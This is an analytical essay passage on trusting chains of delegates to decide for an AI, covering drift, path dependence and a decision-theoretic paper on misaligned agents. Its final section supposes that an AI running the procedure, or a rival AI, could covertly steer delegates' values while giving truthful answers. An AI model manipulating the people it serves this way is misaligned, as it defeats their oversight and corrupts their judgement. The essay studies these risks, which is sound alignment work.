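Someone who trusts a delegate with every decision also trusts them to choose a successor. If the conditions hold at each link, this trust extends to people the first chooser knows nothing about. Suppose Ruth, H1 and H2 all want the same things, Ruth totally trusts H1, and H1 totally trusts H2 in every world Ruth thinks possible. For any decision, H1 can choose an option or let H2 decide, and H1 expects letting H2 decide to be at least as good. Ruth expects H1's choices to be at least as good as her own, so she should expect letting H2 decide to be at least as good as deciding herself.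 The same argument applies to H3 and everyone after them.

This is the best case for a delegation chain, and it requires a lot of trust at each link. H1 must trust H2 in every world Ruth considers possible, not just the likely ones. Small shortfalls in trust may add up over thousands of links.

A local judgement establishes much less. Dorst and colleagues distinguish trusting someone on every question from trusting them on some questions. People defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather, but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. Trust on one question covers only decisions whose results depend on the answer. If tomorrow's Ruth has eaten and slept, today's Ruth has some reason to trust her with the day's ordinary business. The choice of the next delegate depends on far more, including who argues honestly and who will one day understand unfamiliar minds. In the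 earlier example, H2 handed the fate of a planet to her old teacher Ines, and knowing whether H1 had eaten breakfast would not help anyone judge whether that was wise.

A defender of local judgement could make the more modest claim that tomorrow's Ruth is probably no worse than today's at choosing a successor, as long as nothing bad happens in between. Tomorrow's Ruth will know nearly everything that today's Ruth knows, and will have had another day to think. That claim seems right, but it does not show that the chain ends with someone wise. After seven thousand handovers, each to a person who is no worse than the last, the final judge could still be no better than today's Ruth, who can't judge the planet.

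Somebody eventually has to recognise an improvement. On factual matters, they can look at past results. If Ines has often predicted correctly which animals would react to injury, H2 has evidence that she will predict well again. It's less clear what would count as a record of success on moral questions, where nobody can look up the answer afterwards. H2 might notice that people who discuss a question with Ines tend to end up agreeing with her, but a skilled talker with bad views could also persuade them.

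Even when a delegate deserves trust, handing them the decision may not be the best use of their opinion. *Local Trust*, a post on LessWrong, describes a forecaster named Alice who is slightly overconfident. Letting her choose whether to take a bet is still better than choosing without her. But someone who knows she is overconfident would do better still by combining her judgement with their own, for example by lowering her 75% forecast of rain to 70%. Suppose a bet wins £27 if it rains and loses £73 if it stays dry. Alice would take it because it gains £2 on average at a 75% chance of rain, but at 70% it loses £3 on average.

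The simple chain doesn't allow that correction, because it ranks today's actions only by what the final delegate likes. Ruth or H2 may know that Ines has always been too hopeful about sea creatures, but the procedure would ignore this. Christiano and colleagues' fuller version, in which every delegate supplies a utility function, could in principle take such knowledge into account. But the chain is meant for matters the earlier delegates don't understand, and they can't correct Ines on those.

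### A delegate with different values

It is optimistic to assume that values stay shared along a chain meant to run until its members are much wiser. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption and studies when a person, the "principal", should hand decisions to an agent. The agent is usually an AI, but the mathematics would apply equally to a later self. The principal is uncertain about both the agent's beliefs and its values, and each party chooses whatever it expects to turn out best by its own values.

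In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, or leave it shut and get 0. Opening is worth 2 to her on average, so she opens it. If Bob decides for her, he first sees one of the two values that are not in the box. If he wanted what Alice wants, she would get about 2.33 on average. But an opened box is worth either 4 more to him than to her or 3 less, with equal chance, so he sometimes opens a box that Alice would want shut and sometimes leaves one shut that she would want open. Over the twelve equally likely cases, Alice averages about 1.92. Bob's extra information would gain her about 0.33, but his different values lose her about 0.42, so she should decide for herself.

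If their values differed less, or if he had better information, she should delegate to him. People delegate to financial advisers, for example, even though they would rather not pay the fees. Herrmann and colleagues also consider an agent's "reach", the options open to the agent but not to the principal. You can even do better by delegating to someone who is trying to harm you, if the worst they can do is better for you than your own best option. Reach matters less in the simple delegation chain, because every delegate chooses from the same set of possible people and ranks the same actions.

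These are all gains from delegating particular kinds of decision. Delegating every decision requires much more. Let D stand for the fact that the agent has a certain set of beliefs and values. Let u be the principal's utility function and v the agent's, and let E_D be the average weighted by the agent's probabilities. Herrmann and colleagues prove that the principal should be willing to delegate every decision only if, for any two acts a and b and every D that might be true:

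if E_π(u(a) | D) > E_π(u(b) | D), then E_D(v(a)) > E_D(v(b))

The agent must prefer one act to another whenever the principal would do so after learning exactly what the agent believes and values. This condition has been described as near-perfect alignment.

The proof constructs a decision in which any disagreement does harm. Suppose that if D is true, the principal prefers a and the agent prefers b. The decision is between two new acts that have the same result if D is false, but if D is true, one amounts to a and the other to b. The agent picks the one that amounts to b, so the principal would have done better to choose alone.

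This step requires that acts can be combined in this way. Herrmann and colleagues also assume that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values, that an agent indifferent between two acts might take either, and that the principal could get either of two outcomes for certain, one better than the other. Real people don't meet these conditions exactly. The theorem is a standard for complete trust, and it doesn't show that every imperfect delegate will do damage.

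Ruth's probe can illustrate how a small difference in values goes unnoticed in one decision and does harm in another. Suppose a planet of flourishing creatures is worth +10 to her, a planet of suffering ones −10, and an empty one 0. Ruth again thinks flourishing and suffering equally likely, but Ines knows which is true. If Ines shares Ruth's values, she launches only when the creatures would flourish, and Ruth expects 5. Now suppose Ines adds 5 points for the existence of any new form of life. She rates the two outcomes at +15 and −5, so she still launches only when the creatures would flourish, and Ruth loses nothing.

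On another planet, the creatures' suffering might be milder, worth −3 to Ruth. Ines would rate that outcome at +2 and launch, knowing that they would suffer. If she added 15 points instead of 5, she would launch on the first planet too, whatever the creatures' fate. Ruth would then expect 0 from Ines's decision there, the same as from deciding alone, even though Ines knows everything relevant.

### Learning what is good, or coming to want something else

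The theorem allows Ruth to disagree with her delegate today, as long as learning the delegate's beliefs and values would bring her to agree. A wiser delegate can therefore hold views that would astonish her now.

But both papers assume that the chooser can already assign a utility to every outcome. Ruth can't do this for a planet of unfamiliar creatures, which is why she needs a delegate. One way to apply the theorems to her is to treat the worth of the creatures' lives as an unknown fact, like tomorrow's weather. Ruth and Ines then both want whatever is really good, and Ines has better information about what that is. Under this interpretation, delegation can work as it did in the table.

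Someone who doubts that there are such facts will say instead that Ines came to care about strange animals after spending twenty years among people who study them. On this view she gained new wants along with her new knowledge, so the theorem about differing values applies. Her final choice won't settle which description is right, because she would launch the probe whether she had discovered that the creatures' lives are valuable or had merely grown fond of them.

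This makes it hard for Ruth to compare possible later selves. If she scores them by her present values, she will favour those who still see things as she does, and the chain will move very slowly towards understanding anything new. If she scores them by their own values, nearly all of them will score well, because most people approve of what they care about. The philosophers L. A. Paul and Richard Pettigrew have written about choices like this, which affect what a person will later value.

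The chain partly solves this problem for Ruth, because she can judge how a change came about. She may have no opinion on what Ines believes about alien minds, but she can ask whether Ines heard the opposing arguments, had time to think them over, and was free to leave. If so, Ines is more likely to have learned something. But her tastes may only have changed, since that also happens to people who are healthy and in pleasant company. How well the chain works at this link therefore depends partly on a question in moral philosophy that Ruth couldn't answer from any record of Ines's life.

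### A successor too clever to check

Even with shared values, it's hard to trust someone whose thinking is beyond one's own. AI alignment researchers use the term "robust delegation" for the general problem of how to hand power to a more capable successor and be justified in expecting it to pursue one's goals.

A puzzle from mathematical logic shows how difficult it is to pick a wiser delegate if trust has to rest on proof. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) gives a version in which a machine may act only when it has proved a certain statement. To save time, the machine builds an assistant that uses exactly the same rules of proof. When the assistant reports that it has proved the statement, the machine still can't act on the report. Weaver credits Yudkowsky and Herreshoff with this observation.

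The machine knows that the statement is provable by those rules. To conclude that the statement is true, it would also need to know that whatever the rules prove is true. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system of this kind can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. So the machine has to get the whole proof from the assistant and check it line by line, which it can't do if the proof is astronomically long.

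Weaver points out that the problem remains in more complicated cases even if the machine is allowed to act whenever it knows that a suitable proof exists. For example, the machine may know that it could prove a claim for each separate number, and still be unable to prove it for all numbers at once. His solution adds the notion of a statement being "assertible", which means having a perfect rational justification. He constructs systems that can prove that all their own theorems are assertible. To avoid contradiction, these systems leave out the general principle that whatever is assertible is true.

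Ruth doesn't need a proof before she trusts someone, so Löb's theorem does not stop her from appointing Ines. Under the conditions of Dorst and colleagues, it is enough that she expects Ines to decide better. But justifying that expectation raises a similar difficulty. If Ruth judges Ines by her own standards of good reasoning, her judgment is only as reliable as those standards, and she can't use them to establish their own reliability. Ordinary trust has the same problem, but it becomes more serious when the delegate's conclusions affect the whole far future and nobody can check the steps behind them.

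Christiano and colleagues consider the worry that later people may be unable to work out what is good. They reply that these people will have many generations to develop and whatever tools they can invent, including every kind of AI that anyone had in mind in 2021. If that is not enough, Christiano and colleagues see no real hope of a solution.

The chain can include any judge its members could appoint, which is a strong reply to someone who wants to replace it with a different judge. If a council of philosophers or a machine built for moral reasoning is possible and would judge the far future better, a delegate who recognises this can hand the decision over to it.

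But the delegates have to recognise the better judge. A patient who can consult every doctor in the country may still choose a quack. The reply shows that someone in the future will probably be able to answer the question if anyone can, but not that a particular chain, built from choices about who is fed, rested and sensible, will lead to that person. Two chains that both start from Ruth could end with very different judges, and perhaps at most one of those judges would have found the answer.

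The reply also supports only the claim that a chain of delegates does better than other methods. Suppose the best available chain has a one-in-ten chance of reaching a sound judgement about the alien planet, and every other method does worse. The chain would then be the best way to answer the question, but its answer would be a poor reason to do anything irreversible. Ruth's AI could reasonably keep the option open instead, which requires much less wisdom from the final delegate than giving a verdict that the AI will act on tonight.

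## Do values drift as the chain grows longer?

Each delegate has to approve only of the next one, so a chain can end with someone the first person would never have approved of, even if every handover looked sensible to the person who made it. Value drift is a change in values along the chain that the first person would have good reason to reject.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the process may go badly wrong if people make small errors each time they choose whom to trust. They consider this risk reasonable and think nobody can really avoid it. How serious it is depends less on the number of errors than on whether later delegates correct them and whether the errors push in the same direction.

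### Small steps that nobody refuses

The blogger Scott Alexander tells a story about small steps in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012). Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would make him an unstoppable murderer. He refuses, because he doesn't want anyone to die. Then he is offered the same money to take a pill that would reduce his reluctance to murder by only 1%. He accepts, because he would still be unlikely to kill anybody with 99% of his reluctance left, and the money could save lives.

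Gandhi might decide to take five pills and then stop. But the man who decides about the sixth pill has only 95% of Gandhi's pacifism, so he is slightly more willing than Gandhi was to give up a little more of it. The last Gandhi in the series will be a killer if each one is content to become 5% more murderous than he already is.

Each pill changes the standard by which Gandhi judges the next pill. The same can happen in a delegation chain. Ruth, whose AI was deciding about the probe, applies her own standards only once, when she chooses H1. H1 then chooses H2 by H1's standards. If H1 is slightly less troubled by cruelty than Ruth is, H1 may accept an H2 whom Ruth would have turned down.

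Gandhi could protect himself by looking at the whole series before he took the first pill. Local judgement, which covers only a day or so, discourages that kind of foresight. Alexander's remedy is a "fence", a limit that Gandhi sets in advance. For example, a friend could look after the things Gandhi treasures most, with instructions to wreck them all if Gandhi ever swallows a sixth pill.

The story may make drift look more likely than it is, because someone pays Gandhi to change. If he could choose among all possible Gandhis, as Ruth can choose among possible Ruths, he would pick one who had the money and was still a pacifist. A delegate would accept a worse successor only if they gained something by it or failed to notice that the successor was worse.

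*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a man who fails to notice small changes. He wears a device that causes pain, with settings from 0 to 1,000. He receives $10,000 each time he moves up one setting, and he can't feel the difference between any setting and the next, so at each step he prefers to go one higher. But as White (2017) explains, at setting 1,000 he would be in so much pain that he would return all $10 million to have the device turned off.

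This man's values never change. He goes wrong because he compares each setting only with its neighbour. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, yet he also prefers 0 to 1,000, so his preferences are intransitive. Similarity between people isn't transitive either. Ruth trusts tomorrow's Ruth largely because the two are so alike. Each later delegate can trust the next for the same reason, but the ten-thousandth may have little in common with Ruth. Quinn wrote of the self-torturer that "most of us are like him in one way or another", in a passage quoted by Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013).

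The self-torturer would do better to compare each setting with 0, since he can feel the difference between settings that are far apart. Delegates could likewise compare each candidate with Ruth as she was at the start. Quinn's answer was to make a plan and keep to it. According to *The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, he held that a reasonable strategy still binds a person later if it correctly anticipated all the later facts, including what they would come to prefer. The self-torturer can make such a plan if he tries out the settings beforehand, but Ruth can't, because she needs delegates who will understand things she can't anticipate.

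*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes a young Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, she should regard the man who asks as "his corrupted later self". In middle age he asks her to let him revoke the document.

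Parfit contrasts this with asking a friend never to give you cigarettes, even if you beg. The friend can refuse you later because addiction clouds your judgement. But the Russian is thinking clearly, and most people believe that someone of sound mind can always release another person from a promise made to them. Parfit concludes that the Russian's wife can consider herself still bound only if she thinks she made her promise to an earlier self, whom her middle-aged husband has replaced.

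This husband would pass every local check. He is healthy, sober and well fed, and he may have changed so slowly that no single day made a noticeable difference. A chain that began with the young socialist could easily include him, and he would then choose the next delegate. The wife can stop him from taking back the land because the document gives her a veto, but Christiano and colleagues' rule gives nobody such a veto.

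### How quickly small risks add up

Call a delegate "sound" if the first person would have no good reason to reject their values. A link fails when a sound delegate chooses an unsound one. If each link fails with probability e, independently of the others, and nobody ever recovers, then the chance that a chain of n links has no failure is:

(1 − e)ⁿ

A chain that adds one link a day has 10,950 links after thirty years. If one link in 10,000 fails, the chance of reaching thirty years without a failure is about 33%. If one in 100,000 fails, it is about 90%. Over three hundred years, which is how far ahead Ruth's AI has to look, those chances fall to about 1 in 57,000 and 33%. To have a 90% chance over three hundred years, a chain would need a failure rate of about one link in a million.

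Nobody has measured the real rate, so these figures show only how strongly the result depends on it. A person who chooses well on 9,999 days out of 10,000 is very reliable by ordinary standards, but not reliable enough here.

Taking fewer, longer steps doesn't help by itself. A daily risk of 1 in 10,000 is the same as a yearly risk of about 3.6%, and thirty yearly links at that rate again leave a 33% chance that none fails. Shorter steps reduce the total risk only if people judge a day so much better than a year that it makes up for the extra links. Christiano and colleagues have some reason to expect this, because a person can understand most of what happens to them in a day.

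Failures may not be independent, either. Suppose nine people in ten have no tendency to choose badly, while the tenth has a hidden weakness that makes one link in 1,000 fail. The average failure rate is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance of thirty years without a failure rises from 33% to 90%. All the risk falls on the people with the weakness, whose chains are almost certain to fail. Extra care at each link would help them little unless somebody discovered the weakness.

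### Why correction matters more than length

So far, one failure ruins the chain for good. People do recover from bad periods, though, and an unsound delegate might choose a sound successor. Let r be the probability of this at each link, and let sₙ be the probability that the nth delegate is sound. Then:

sₙ₊₁ = (1 − e)sₙ + r(1 − sₙ)

The first part counts sound delegates who choose well, and the second counts unsound ones whose successors recover. In a long chain, the probability settles at the value where the two kinds of change balance:

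s = r / (r + e)

The table assumes that the first person is sound and that one link in 10,000 fails.

| Chance of recovery at each link | Sound after 30 years | Sound after 300 years | Sound in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | Less than 0.01% | 0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 36% | 9% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 56% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 91% | 91% |

With a recovery rate of 1 in 1,000, the chain is as safe after three centuries as after thirty years, and extending it further does no harm. Without recovery, even a failure rate ten times lower only delays the decline. A chain's designer would therefore gain more from helping delegates notice and undo mistakes than from shortening the chain.

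The chance of recovery depends on what went wrong. A delegate who is exhausted or has believed a false rumour is making a mistake by their own standards, and will probably correct it once they have slept or learned the facts. Gandhi after forty pills sees nothing to correct, and might even regard his old pacifism as a fault he has outgrown. For changes like this, r may be close to zero.

The delegation chain has an advantage over ordinary people because delegates can choose people from other possible worlds. A delegate who regrets the last twenty years can name a version of Ruth who lived those years differently, whereas a real person can only try to do better from now on. But this helps only with errors that delegates come to regret.

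The formula r/(r + e) also has a less welcome consequence, because it does not include the starting point. If Ruth and a cruel man both start chains with the same rates of failure and recovery, their final delegates are equally likely to be sound. That is good news in the cruel man's case, but it also means that Ruth's own values no longer affect the result. The result depends on the rule of succession, meaning how delegates choose, from which candidates, and with what information.

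In the discussion beneath his post *Mahatma Armstrong* (Armstrong, 2013), Armstrong made a similar point about Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. He suggested looking at the set of end points that a process of moral improvement leads to. If there are very few, the process determines the outcome more than the initial values do. He imagined ten trillion moral starting points that lead to only a thousand end points, and concluded that such a process must be flawed.

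One commenter disagreed, because a process of improvement may well have fewer satisfactory end points than starting points. People who start with thousands of different wrong answers to a sum should all end with the same right one. So convergence would reassure Ruth if the chain led people towards the truth, and worry her if it only made them more alike. She can't tell which has happened from the number of end points alone.

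### When the errors lean the same way

Psychologists have studied this kind of chain in the laboratory using iterated learning, in which each person learns from the previous person's answers and then gives answers for the next person to learn from. People pass on languages, legends and social norms in roughly this way.

Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved in 2005 what happens if all the learners reason by Bayes's rule, the standard rule for changing one's beliefs in the light of evidence. Each learner begins with a prior, p(h), which is how probable they consider each hypothesis h before seeing any data. After seeing data d, their probability for h becomes:

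p(h | d) = p(d | h) p(h) / p(d)

The learner picks a hypothesis at random according to these probabilities and produces new data from it for the next learner. If everyone has the same prior, then under fairly general conditions the probability that a learner holds hypothesis h approaches p(h) as the chain grows longer, whatever data the first learner was given.

To see why the prior is the resting point, suppose that the learners at some stage hold each hypothesis j with probability p(j). The data they produce then have exactly the overall probabilities p(d) that the next learners expect. So the chance that the next learner picks hypothesis i is:

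Σ p(i | d) p(d) = p(i), summed over all possible data d

Nothing changes from then on.

A small example shows how fast this can happen. Suppose there are two hypotheses, A and B, and every learner gives A a prior probability of 90%. Each learner sees one piece of data, which points to the previous learner's hypothesis 95% of the time. A learner who follows a believer in B switches to A about 36% of the time (r), and a learner who follows a believer in A switches to B about 4% of the time (e). So r/(r + e) is 90%, the same as the prior. Even if the first learner believes B, the learner ten places later has an 89% chance of believing A.

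In 2007, Kalish, Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky tested the theorem on 288 psychology students. On each trial, a student saw a horizontal bar and used a slider to set the height of a vertical bar that was supposed to go with it. For the first 50 trials, the computer then displayed the correct height. For the next 50 it gave no feedback, and the student's answers were shown to the next student as the correct heights. The next student did not know where they came from.

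The researchers arranged the students in 32 "families" of nine generations each. Eight families started from a rule in which longer bars went with taller ones, eight from the reverse, eight from a U-shaped rule, and eight from pairs matched at random. Within a few generations, 28 of the 32 families had settled on a straight, rising line, the relation people had learned most easily in earlier experiments. Three families ended with a falling line, and one had not settled by the ninth generation.

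The students may not all have learned with the same prior. *Homogeneity of Memory Errors in Abstract Visual Pattern Recall* suggests that a rising line may instead be what people guess when they can't remember. The difference hardly matters for a delegation chain, because in both cases a habit shared by everyone in the chain replaced what the first person was taught.

Even a weak habit can be enough. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes two experiments in which people passed on a small artificial language. Its initial unpredictable variation gradually disappeared as one person after another learned it, although each had only a weak tendency to remove it. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* suggests that the strength of such a tendency may be unrelated to how strongly it shows in the final result.

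In Ruth's chain, every delegate might slightly prefer a cheerful successor to a gloomy one. Each choice seems harmless and even sensible, since cheerful people are often healthier. After ten thousand choices, though, the chain could reach someone who stays cheerful when told that millions of creatures are in pain. No delegate would have chosen this outcome, and there would be no single day when things went wrong. This bias is more dangerous than random error, because random errors in opposite directions can cancel.

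Delegating to machines would not necessarily avoid the problem. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* reports a similar convergence when AI systems repeatedly turn text into images and back again, though the study concerns pictures, not values.

The analogy is limited because none of these learners chose their successors. *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* points out that iterated learning shows where a culture settles without anything like selection. In the delegation chain, selection happens at every link. If Ruth's delegates choose people who remember her concerns and take them seriously, they could preserve values that would soon vanish from a chain of learners. If they select for a fault they all share, it will grow faster than it would in the laboratory.

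Each later student also had only the previous student's answers to learn from, and could not see the original bars or ask what the first student had been taught. Delegates can study records of Ruth, question the AI about her, and keep learning about the world. With fresh evidence at each link, their factual judgments should improve along the chain. It is harder to say what would count as fresh evidence about whether Ruth was right to care about something.

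### Telling drift from growth

Ruth doesn't want her delegates to keep all her present values. People in the past accepted slavery, and delegates who kept all of those people's values would have accepted it too. She wants to allow moral growth but prevent drift, so somebody has to judge whether a change in values is growth or drift.

In his post, Armstrong imagines a series of versions of himself. It starts with a wish to be more altruistic, and his concern widens until the seventh version dislikes the destruction of mere objects. In a comment, Yudkowsky imagines showing this series to a young AI as an example of what it should never do. The AI asks him to identify the first forbidden step and state the general rule against it. In another commenter's continuation of the dialogue, the human admits that he isn't clever enough to answer and asks the AI to make him a little cleverer. The AI asks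 for a rule that determines which upgrades are safe.

The other commenters disagreed about which step was the first bad one. One said it was the first step, because nobody who didn't know what they were doing would get several steps right by luck. Another said only the last step was bad, because there were reasons for all the earlier ones. This is the self-torturer's problem again, except that the self-torturer knows pain is bad.

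The simplest safeguard is to let the first person veto any delegate they find objectionable. One commenter pointed out that a profoundly racist person would then reject every version of themselves who had stopped being racist. As a compromise, the commenter proposed letting the AI go only two or three steps beyond what the person now accepts, with a limit that could be changed later. This would keep drift small, but Ruth might need many more steps to understand alien minds.

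Another proposal was to simulate an argument between the first version and the seventh, and to count the change as growth if the seventh could persuade the first. Someone asked whether persuasion by hypnosis would qualify. The seventh version might sincerely believe that hypnosis is an ethical way to explain things to a slower mind. If the two versions disagree about what counts as a fair argument, they can't settle that disagreement by arguing. Manipulation also becomes a concern if somebody sets out to influence a delegate.

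Drift also shouldn't be defined as whatever the first person dislikes. Lukas Gloor compared critics of the seventh Armstrong to an eighteenth-century white man who refuses Black people their rights because women might be next. He argued that the first Armstrong should have no vote on the final values until he has gone through all the arguments for them. Another commenter imagined children who learn that they will come to care more about work and less about play, and look for a way to prevent it.

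Drift here means a change that the first person in the chain would have good reason to reject, not merely one they would reject. This definition is fair but hard to apply, because nobody in or near the chain can be relied on to classify every case correctly. Ruth, the first person, may not understand the reasons. Her delegates understand them better, but they have already changed. An outsider would judge by their own values.

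Some evidence is still available. In middle age, Parfit's Russian might say that he has studied farming and that dividing the estate would leave the peasants with plots too small to live on. He might also have grown used to being rich. His wife could ask whether he had changed his mind about other people's estates or only his own. She could check whether he still understood his old arguments and could say what was wrong with them, and whether other socialists who studied farming had reached the same view without inheriting anything. A change of values that benefits the person who changed deserves more suspicion than one that leaves them worse off.

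Narrow elicitation should answer most of the questions these tests rely on, and the tests would probably expose the husband who got used to his comforts. They would help less with someone like Ines, whose record leaves open whether she discovered something or only acquired new tastes.

### One person, several endings

Two chains can also begin with the same Ruth and end with judges who disagree. This is path dependence, which means that early events still affect the result after a long time. A commenter on *Mahatma Armstrong* described how it might happen. No brain can hold all the knowledge in the universe, so someone has to decide what a person learns and in what order. The commenter might care more about other people after a hundred heartwarming stories, and less after a hundred stories of people treating each other badly.

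A simple model from probability theory, Pólya's urn, shows how large the effect can be. Ruth puts two slips of paper in a hat, one marked "kind" and one marked "cruel". Each day she draws a slip, reads a story of that type, and returns the slip along with a new one of the same type. The more kind stories she has read, the more likely she is to read another. After a few thousand days, the proportion of kind stories hardly changes from year to year, but when she began, every proportion from 0 to 100% was equally likely. There is a one in five chance that a single type will make up more than 90% of her reading.

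If Ruth watched only one such chain, she might take its stability as a sign that it had arrived at her true opinion. She would have to run several to see that they settle on different opinions. Chains remain apart when each change makes a return less likely. In the model of failure and recovery, by contrast, the effect of the starting point fades in every chain because delegates can always move from one condition to the other.

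Very small differences could determine which path Ruth's chain takes. If she scores one candidate at 8.01 and another at 8.00, the first becomes H1 and the second drops out. Suppose they differ only in that one met an old friend on the way to work and the other missed the bus. That meeting might influence which city Ruth lives in five years later, whom she marries, and what she comes to believe about animals.

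Divergence between chains is a problem when the final judges give opposite answers to the question the AI has to decide. If one chain ends with a musician and another with a botanist, but both would keep the probe on the ground for now, the AI can do as they both wish. The post *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* is fairly optimistic about what powerful people would want after long reflection, but it allows that humans might diverge radically as they reflect and change themselves. If different versions of Ruth can also diverge, she will have to ask why she should accept the verdict of the judge her chain happens to reach.

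### The comparison with ordinary life

Christiano and colleagues reply that people already live this way. What someone does today affects who they will be tomorrow, and that future self makes the next choice. Anyone who hopes to be wiser by seventy relies on the same "bucket brigade", a line of people passing buckets of water from hand to hand. In the delegation chain, an AI also finds out what kind of tomorrow each person wants and acts to bring it about. People can remain as cautious about changing themselves as they were before AI.

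The paper doesn't claim that the chain certainly leads somewhere good. It treats this as basically the same question as whether human life would lead somewhere good without AI. Any delegate could hand the decision to a machine, but the paper treats it as more important that people who choose the cautious path can keep up with everyone else.

This is a strong reply to anyone who demands a guarantee. The ideals of Parfit's Russian faded without any AI. If the far future will depend on how people gradually change in any case, then gradual change is not a special objection to the chain. A fair critic has to argue that drift would be worse in the chain than in ordinary life, and there are at least some reasons to think so.

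A human life lasts about 30,000 days, and nobody passes on their values for three centuries without interruption. Children grow up with some of their parents' values, but they also rebel, move away and listen to strangers. These newcomers, whom no one selected for their opinions, may help societies correct themselves. Ruth's delegates could hand over to somebody's rebellious grandchild, but they won't if they always prefer people like themselves. A chain of near copies of Ruth may therefore recover from its errors less often than a society does.

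Speed matters too. If Ruth really lived through thirty years, her friends could notice in the tenth year that she had become callous, and argue with her or stop taking her advice. The AI predicts all thirty years before it acts, so no real person can step in between one link and the next, though the AI might predict the friends' objections and a predicted Ruth might listen to them. Delegates with powerful technology might also change themselves more in a day than people now do in ten years, and then a judgement about one day would no longer be about a small change.

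The largest difference may be the range of choices. People have only limited control over who they become, and much of the change in their character is accidental. In the chain, each delegate picks their favourite from everyone the AI is considering. Suppose a trait such as the enjoyment of praise varies among a person's possible selves tomorrow along a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. If chance picks each day's self, the changes mostly cancel, and after 10,000 days the person has typically moved about 100 units in one direction or the other.

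If each delegate instead picks the candidate with the most of this trait out of ten, the average gain is about 1.5 units a day, which adds up to about 15,000 units. Even if the delegates don't care about the trait, a correlation of only 0.01 with whatever they are looking for still raises it by about 150 units on average, which is more than chance would usually produce. With a million candidates a day instead of ten, the effect would be about three times as large. Real traits can't grow without limit, but the calculation shows how repeated selection can turn a barely detectable preference into a large change.

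Delegates can reduce this effect by being cautious in the way Christiano and colleagues recommend. They can reject candidates who have obviously come to harm, then accept a typical one from the rest instead of searching for the best. They can compare candidates with Ruth as well as with themselves, and keep in touch with people who disagree with them. The chain also gives them truthful answers about what happened to each candidate, which nobody has in ordinary life. A chain run this way might drift less than an ordinary life. But the procedure as written has every delegate pick a favourite and requires none of these precautions, so Ruth would have to count on her delegates to take them.

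## Can someone steer the chain unnoticed?

Values can drift along a chain by accident, but somebody might also steer them deliberately. A company, a rival AI or the AI that runs the procedure could try to change what Ruth's later delegates want, in ways that neither she nor they would notice. Truthful answers to plain questions don't protect her against this.

### What a truthful answer can leave out

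Tomorrow's Ruth will find it harder to tell whether a clever acquaintance has talked her into a position she wouldn't really endorse than whether she has eaten or been shot. Christiano and colleagues also imagine a virus that has few visible effects at first but later transforms a person's long-term values.

Narrow elicitation misses such things because of what counts as a truthful answer. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7. Nobody expects an explanation beyond chance. Even if tiny machines in Bob's brain made him say 7, Christiano and colleagues would accept "chance" as the AI's answer, because most people understand the machines no better than they understand the chemistry of neurons. But if Alice asks for the capital of France and Bob says Paris, people would explain that he learned it at school. If a machine has replaced the part of his brain that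 held this memory and now supplies the answer, an AI that gives that explanation is plainly wrong.

An AI can therefore answer "chance" whether random events changed Ruth's mind or somebody planned the change using a method she can't understand. It can still tell her whether the happy people on camera are really alive. The authors doubted that their techniques could do more than this, so they decided not to ask the AI about subtle manipulation.

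### The paperclip advertisement

In the main example, a person watches a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible to exist. Nothing looks wrong over the next five years, but at the end of them the viewer decides that paperclips are great and starts spending their time making them.

Suppose Ruth sees the advertisement. Each day's Ruth is healthy and sensible, and hands over to the next day's Ruth. The final delegate loves paperclips, so the AI helps fill the world with them. The AI has no reason to warn Ruth about the advertisement, because the final delegate is glad she saw it.

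The defence proposed by Christiano and colleagues relies on manipulation being rare unless somebody selects their actions very carefully. Ruth could have seen many other advertisements in those ten seconds, and hardly any would have had this effect. She doesn't know how advertisements affect her values, so beforehand she doesn't much care which one she sees. She would be equally willing to delegate to any of the Ruths who saw different ones, and almost all of those Ruths would think a world full of paperclips is bad.

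The AI can therefore average their opinions. Let h₁, h₂, …, h_N be possible selves whom today's person trusts equally beforehand, and let V(h, w) again be how much person h likes world w. The average score of a world is:

V̄(w) = (1/N) × [V(h₁, w) + V(h₂, w) + … + V(h_N, w)]

Here is an example with a hundred Ruths and invented scores:

| | Paperclip future | Ordinary future |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 99 Ruths who saw other advertisements | 0 | 60 |
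| The Ruth who saw the marketer's advertisement | 100 | 60 |
| Average of all 100 | 1 | 60 |

The paperclip future would win 100 to 60 if the AI asked only the Ruth who saw the marketer's advertisement, but it loses 1 to 60 when the AI asks all the Ruths. Nobody has to discover how the advertisement worked, or even that it was manipulative.

If scores are capped at 100, the marketer would have to win over more than 60 of the 100 Ruths to change the result. Without a cap, one fanatical Ruth could outvote the rest by using bigger numbers, as the materialist Ruth did when she scored the biologist.

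Averaging also suppresses rare good influences. Suppose one of the hundred Ruths sits next to a vet on a train and learns something important about pain in fish. Unless today's Ruth can tell that this conversation would make her wiser, the better-informed Ruth gets the same one-hundredth of the vote as the paperclip lover. If she could tell, she would prefer that self to the others, and the AI would not average them.

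### When persuasion is common

The defence is weaker if people try to manipulate Ruth in every possible future. Averaging over a hundred Ruths won't help much if the same political movement has misled most of them.

In Christiano's post *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, two people, Alice and Bob, need to talk to each other to work out what they want, but either could mislead the other or exploit the other's fears. They could separate and think alone, perhaps for a very long time, but then they couldn't learn from each other. Christiano wasn't sure there was any clean solution.

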